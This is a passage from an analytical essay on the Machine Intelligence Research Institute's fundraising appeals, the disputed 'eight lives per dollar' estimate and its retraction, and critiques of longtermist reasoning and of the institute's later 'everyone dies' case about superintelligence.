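The institute's revenue rose from $426,000 in 2008 to over $1.6 million in 2012, but its arguments may not have caused the increase. LessWrong opened and grew in those years, and Timelines Wiki records a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. Sponsors were also matching other people's gifts, and a few rich donors could change the total substantially by themselves. The official appeals didn't mention how many lives were at stake, so a successful drive is no evidence that such numbers persuade donors. The accounts also don't show who would have donated if they hadn't been put off.

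The institute could have run a clean test by sending two versions of an appeal to randomly chosen people, one with the number and one without. If 2% responded to the version without it and 3% to the version with it, each version would have to go to about 3,800 people for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. LessWrong had enough visitors for that, but the institute doesn't seem to have tried it. Even a successful test would have measured how many people donated better than how much they gave, because the total depended so heavily on a few donors.

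In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to think about a catastrophe that kills most of humanity and one that kills everybody. People thought it important to prevent extinction, but they mostly didn't see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster from which humanity could recover. More people saw it that way when told that the future would be good. Describing the long future can therefore change how people judge extinction, but this doesn't show whether it gets them to donate.

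Earlier research on charity gives some reason to doubt that huge stakes persuade donors. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more than twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced what they gave. The participants were ordinary people making small gifts to help people already alive. LessWrong members had trained themselves to resist favoring one person's story over statistics, so an appeal that worked on them could easily fail with everyone else.

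### Kruel's list and Salamon's caveat

If extreme claims put people off, the institute could have made them sound less extreme. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong member, objected that you are as confident as you happen to be, and that changing how confident you appear is equivalent to lying. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, multifoliaterose answered that giving the reasons before the conclusion makes the conclusion sound less arrogant without deceiving anyone. He was right, and his point also suggests a problem with repeating a figure like eight lives per dollar by itself, since the listener gets the conclusion without any reasons.

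In September 2013, Alexander Kruel published a list of numbers connected with the institute on his blog. One line credited Salamon with the claim that each dollar donated to the institute saves eight lives. Muehlhauser complained that Kruel had left out important context, especially Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much, but in the same comment he rejected her claim that the calculation was robust.

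Another defender of the institute accused Kruel of three misrepresentations. The first objection was that Salamon's estimate hadn't been about donations to the institute, but her 2009 comment on LessWrong contradicts this. The second, that she had surrounded the estimate with disclaimers, had some merit. But quoting only the disclaimers would also have been misleading, because Salamon had weakened them herself.

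The third accusation against Kruel was that his list omitted Salamon's retraction of the estimate. She retracted it only in the argument that followed the list, so he could hardly have included it. Whatever its faults, the list prompted a correction that nobody at the institute had published in the previous four years.

Much of the argument was about Kruel himself. One member called him an unreliable narrator on anything to do with the institute, and another replied that he hadn't been unreliable in this case. Kruel had admitted that he often mocked the institute when serious criticism would have been better. He later tried to make peace, and a member pressed Muehlhauser to respond. In the discussion of *Breaking the vicious cycle*, Muehlhauser wrote that he wasn't sure the institute wanted to add counterclaims to Kruel's posts, and described Kruel's criticisms as an "uneven mix" that included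 some reasonably fair ones. Kruel's reputation is a reason to check the original, which in this case anyone could watch.

A reader asked whether Muehlhauser's disagreement was now the institute's official position. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had no official positions on research questions, just as a university laboratory has no official opinion about when advanced AI will arrive. That is reasonable for research, but Salamon had been telling a potential donor what his money would buy. A charity can correct that kind of claim, as GiveWell had done with VillageReach, without imposing a view of AI on its staff.

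### Stating a rough estimate fairly

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* comes closer to a fair presentation than Kruel's list or Salamon's headline. Its writer showed every input, stated that he had counted only people now alive, and admitted that he was suspicious of the result, so readers could attack the inputs one at a time. Nobody caught the multiplication error, though, even with the working there to check.

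A donor also needs to know how much the result could change with different inputs. Salamon's inputs give a result more than 20 million times higher than the five pessimistic inputs considered earlier, and a warning not to trust the calculation too much gives a donor no idea that the difference is so large.

Warnings of this kind also cost the speaker very little. Suppose a donor takes the warning seriously, gives Salamon's inputs only a 1% chance of being right and otherwise believes the pessimistic ones. The expected result is

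$$0.01 \times 8 = 0.08$$

lives per dollar, plus a negligible amount from the pessimistic case. That is one life for $12.50, which is still over a hundred times better than GiveWell's estimate for mosquito nets. If the donor's chance is 0.001% instead, the cost is $12,500 per life and the nets are better. The choice depends on whether the optimistic case deserves 1% or 0.001%, and a general admission of uncertainty doesn't help with that.

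An honest version would therefore have to tell the donor that nearly all the expected lives come from the optimistic case, and give reasons for thinking that case likely enough to matter. It would also have to mention the chance that the work does harm, which Salamon's calculation left out. This would take more than one line on a slide, but it might still persuade a donor.

### Neglect and harm

The most serious complaint is that believing the stakes are astronomical makes present suffering look trivial and can make extreme measures look justified. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, argued this in the 2021 essay *Against longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority. Torres pointed to Bostrom's remark in an early paper that even history's worst catastrophes were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of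 life". Bostrom had called them tragic for the people affected, but small compared with the fate of humanity as a whole.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the charge to the AI industry in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, whose ideals they traced to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that people inspired by these movements build AI systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use talk of safety and the good of humanity to avoid being held to account.

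Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, made a related argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks that settling space on the scale its enthusiasts imagine is not remotely realistic, and that belief in such a future gives technology billionaires a moral excuse for gathering more wealth and power. If he is right about space, Bostrom's larger estimates of future lives fail, but the estimate of 10^16 lives on Earth is unaffected.

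The charge of neglect is partly accurate, since the argument is meant to move money away from other causes. The institute spent about $1.3 million in 2012. At $1,600 per life, the same sum spent on mosquito nets would have saved about 800 people. Not all of the institute's donors would have bought nets, and Thiel presumably wouldn't have. But those who would have were giving up a chance to save lives, and supporters of the institute generally accepted this and thought the trade was worth making.

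Harming people deliberately is another matter. Anyone who decides by expected lives alone will accept the deaths of k people in exchange for cutting the risk of extinction by Δp whenever

$$\Delta p \times N > k$$

where N is the number of lives at stake. With 10^16 lives, killing a million people comes out as worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely by more than one part in ten billion. No critic had to invent this conclusion. It follows from the same multiplication that made a small donation look so valuable.

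Defenders of the argument block the inference that huge stakes justify harmful acts in two ways. One is to say that some acts are wrong whatever the calculation shows. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that his principle of minimising existential risk was a rule of thumb, since there are clearly other moral aims. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had publicly rejected the inference in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, well before Torres accused anyone of making it. He argued that people are too good at deceiving themselves to trust their own reasons for breaking moral rules. When somebody concludes that seizing power or killing an innocent person would serve the greater good, he thought, the most likely explanation is that their reasoning has gone wrong.

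The other defence is that nobody can know that a terrible act will lower the risk of extinction by one part in ten billion. The act would certainly harm its victims, its distant benefits are guesswork, and it might easily make things worse by destroying trust. This is true, but relying on it is risky for the institute because donors couldn't measure the effect of their gifts that precisely either. If ignorance of tiny effects is enough to rule out the atrocity, it also weakens the case for donating. The moral limit is the better defence because it forbids the atrocity without weakening that case.

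Critics gained new evidence in March 2023, when Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to stop such training. He was describing how states should enforce an agreement, not encouraging private violence, but he was still asking them to endanger very many people on the basis of a forecast.

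The case for that proposal doesn't depend on counting future generations. If enforcement brings a 1% chance of a war that kills a billion people, the expected loss is 10 million lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, enforcement is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. With 10^16 lives at stake, the threshold falls to one in a billion. Either count can justify frightening policies, but someone who counts only the living has to claim an effect large enough for other people to argue about.

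### Appeals based on people now alive

The institute's recent public case is of this second kind. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they want governments to prevent this by international agreement. Readers and their children are among those in danger, so someone who cares nothing about lives that might never begin has as much reason to be alarmed as a total utilitarian.

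They present extinction as what will happen by default, a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky's earlier "easily larger than 10%". Because they don't ask readers to act on a remote possibility, their case doesn't resemble Pascal's mugging, but it depends entirely on their argument that AI is that dangerous.

Economic reasoning supports the move away from appeals to future generations. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth about $100,000, more than the country's annual output per person. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses similar reasoning in a model. Across its simulations, the best level of spending to reduce the danger averages more than 8% of GDP, even with no weight given to later generations. By comparison, the United States spent about 4% of GDP on limiting Covid-19. Adding a modest concern for future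 people raises the model's average substantially. The exceptions to high spending are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, which is close to what sceptics of the institute believed in 2012.

Critics have since turned to the newer argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They began by noting that their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world, and objected that no evidence could count against the book's prediction. One reader on the EA Forum, where a copy was posted, thought they were wrong to insist on empirical evidence and pointed out that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand years earlier. The three have a commercial interest in the answer, and the institute has an interest in its donations. Neither interest settles whether the prediction is testable,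 but donors who found the figure of eight lives per dollar hard to check will find "everyone dies" no easier to check.

The institute also ran a fundraiser that year. In the comments, MIRI (2025) explained that its past record was hard to use as a guide because it intended to try things unlike anything it had tried before. It suggested that the book and its publicity were a partial exception. Those had been new to the institute too, so donors could judge at least a little from how they had gone whether it could succeed at unfamiliar work.
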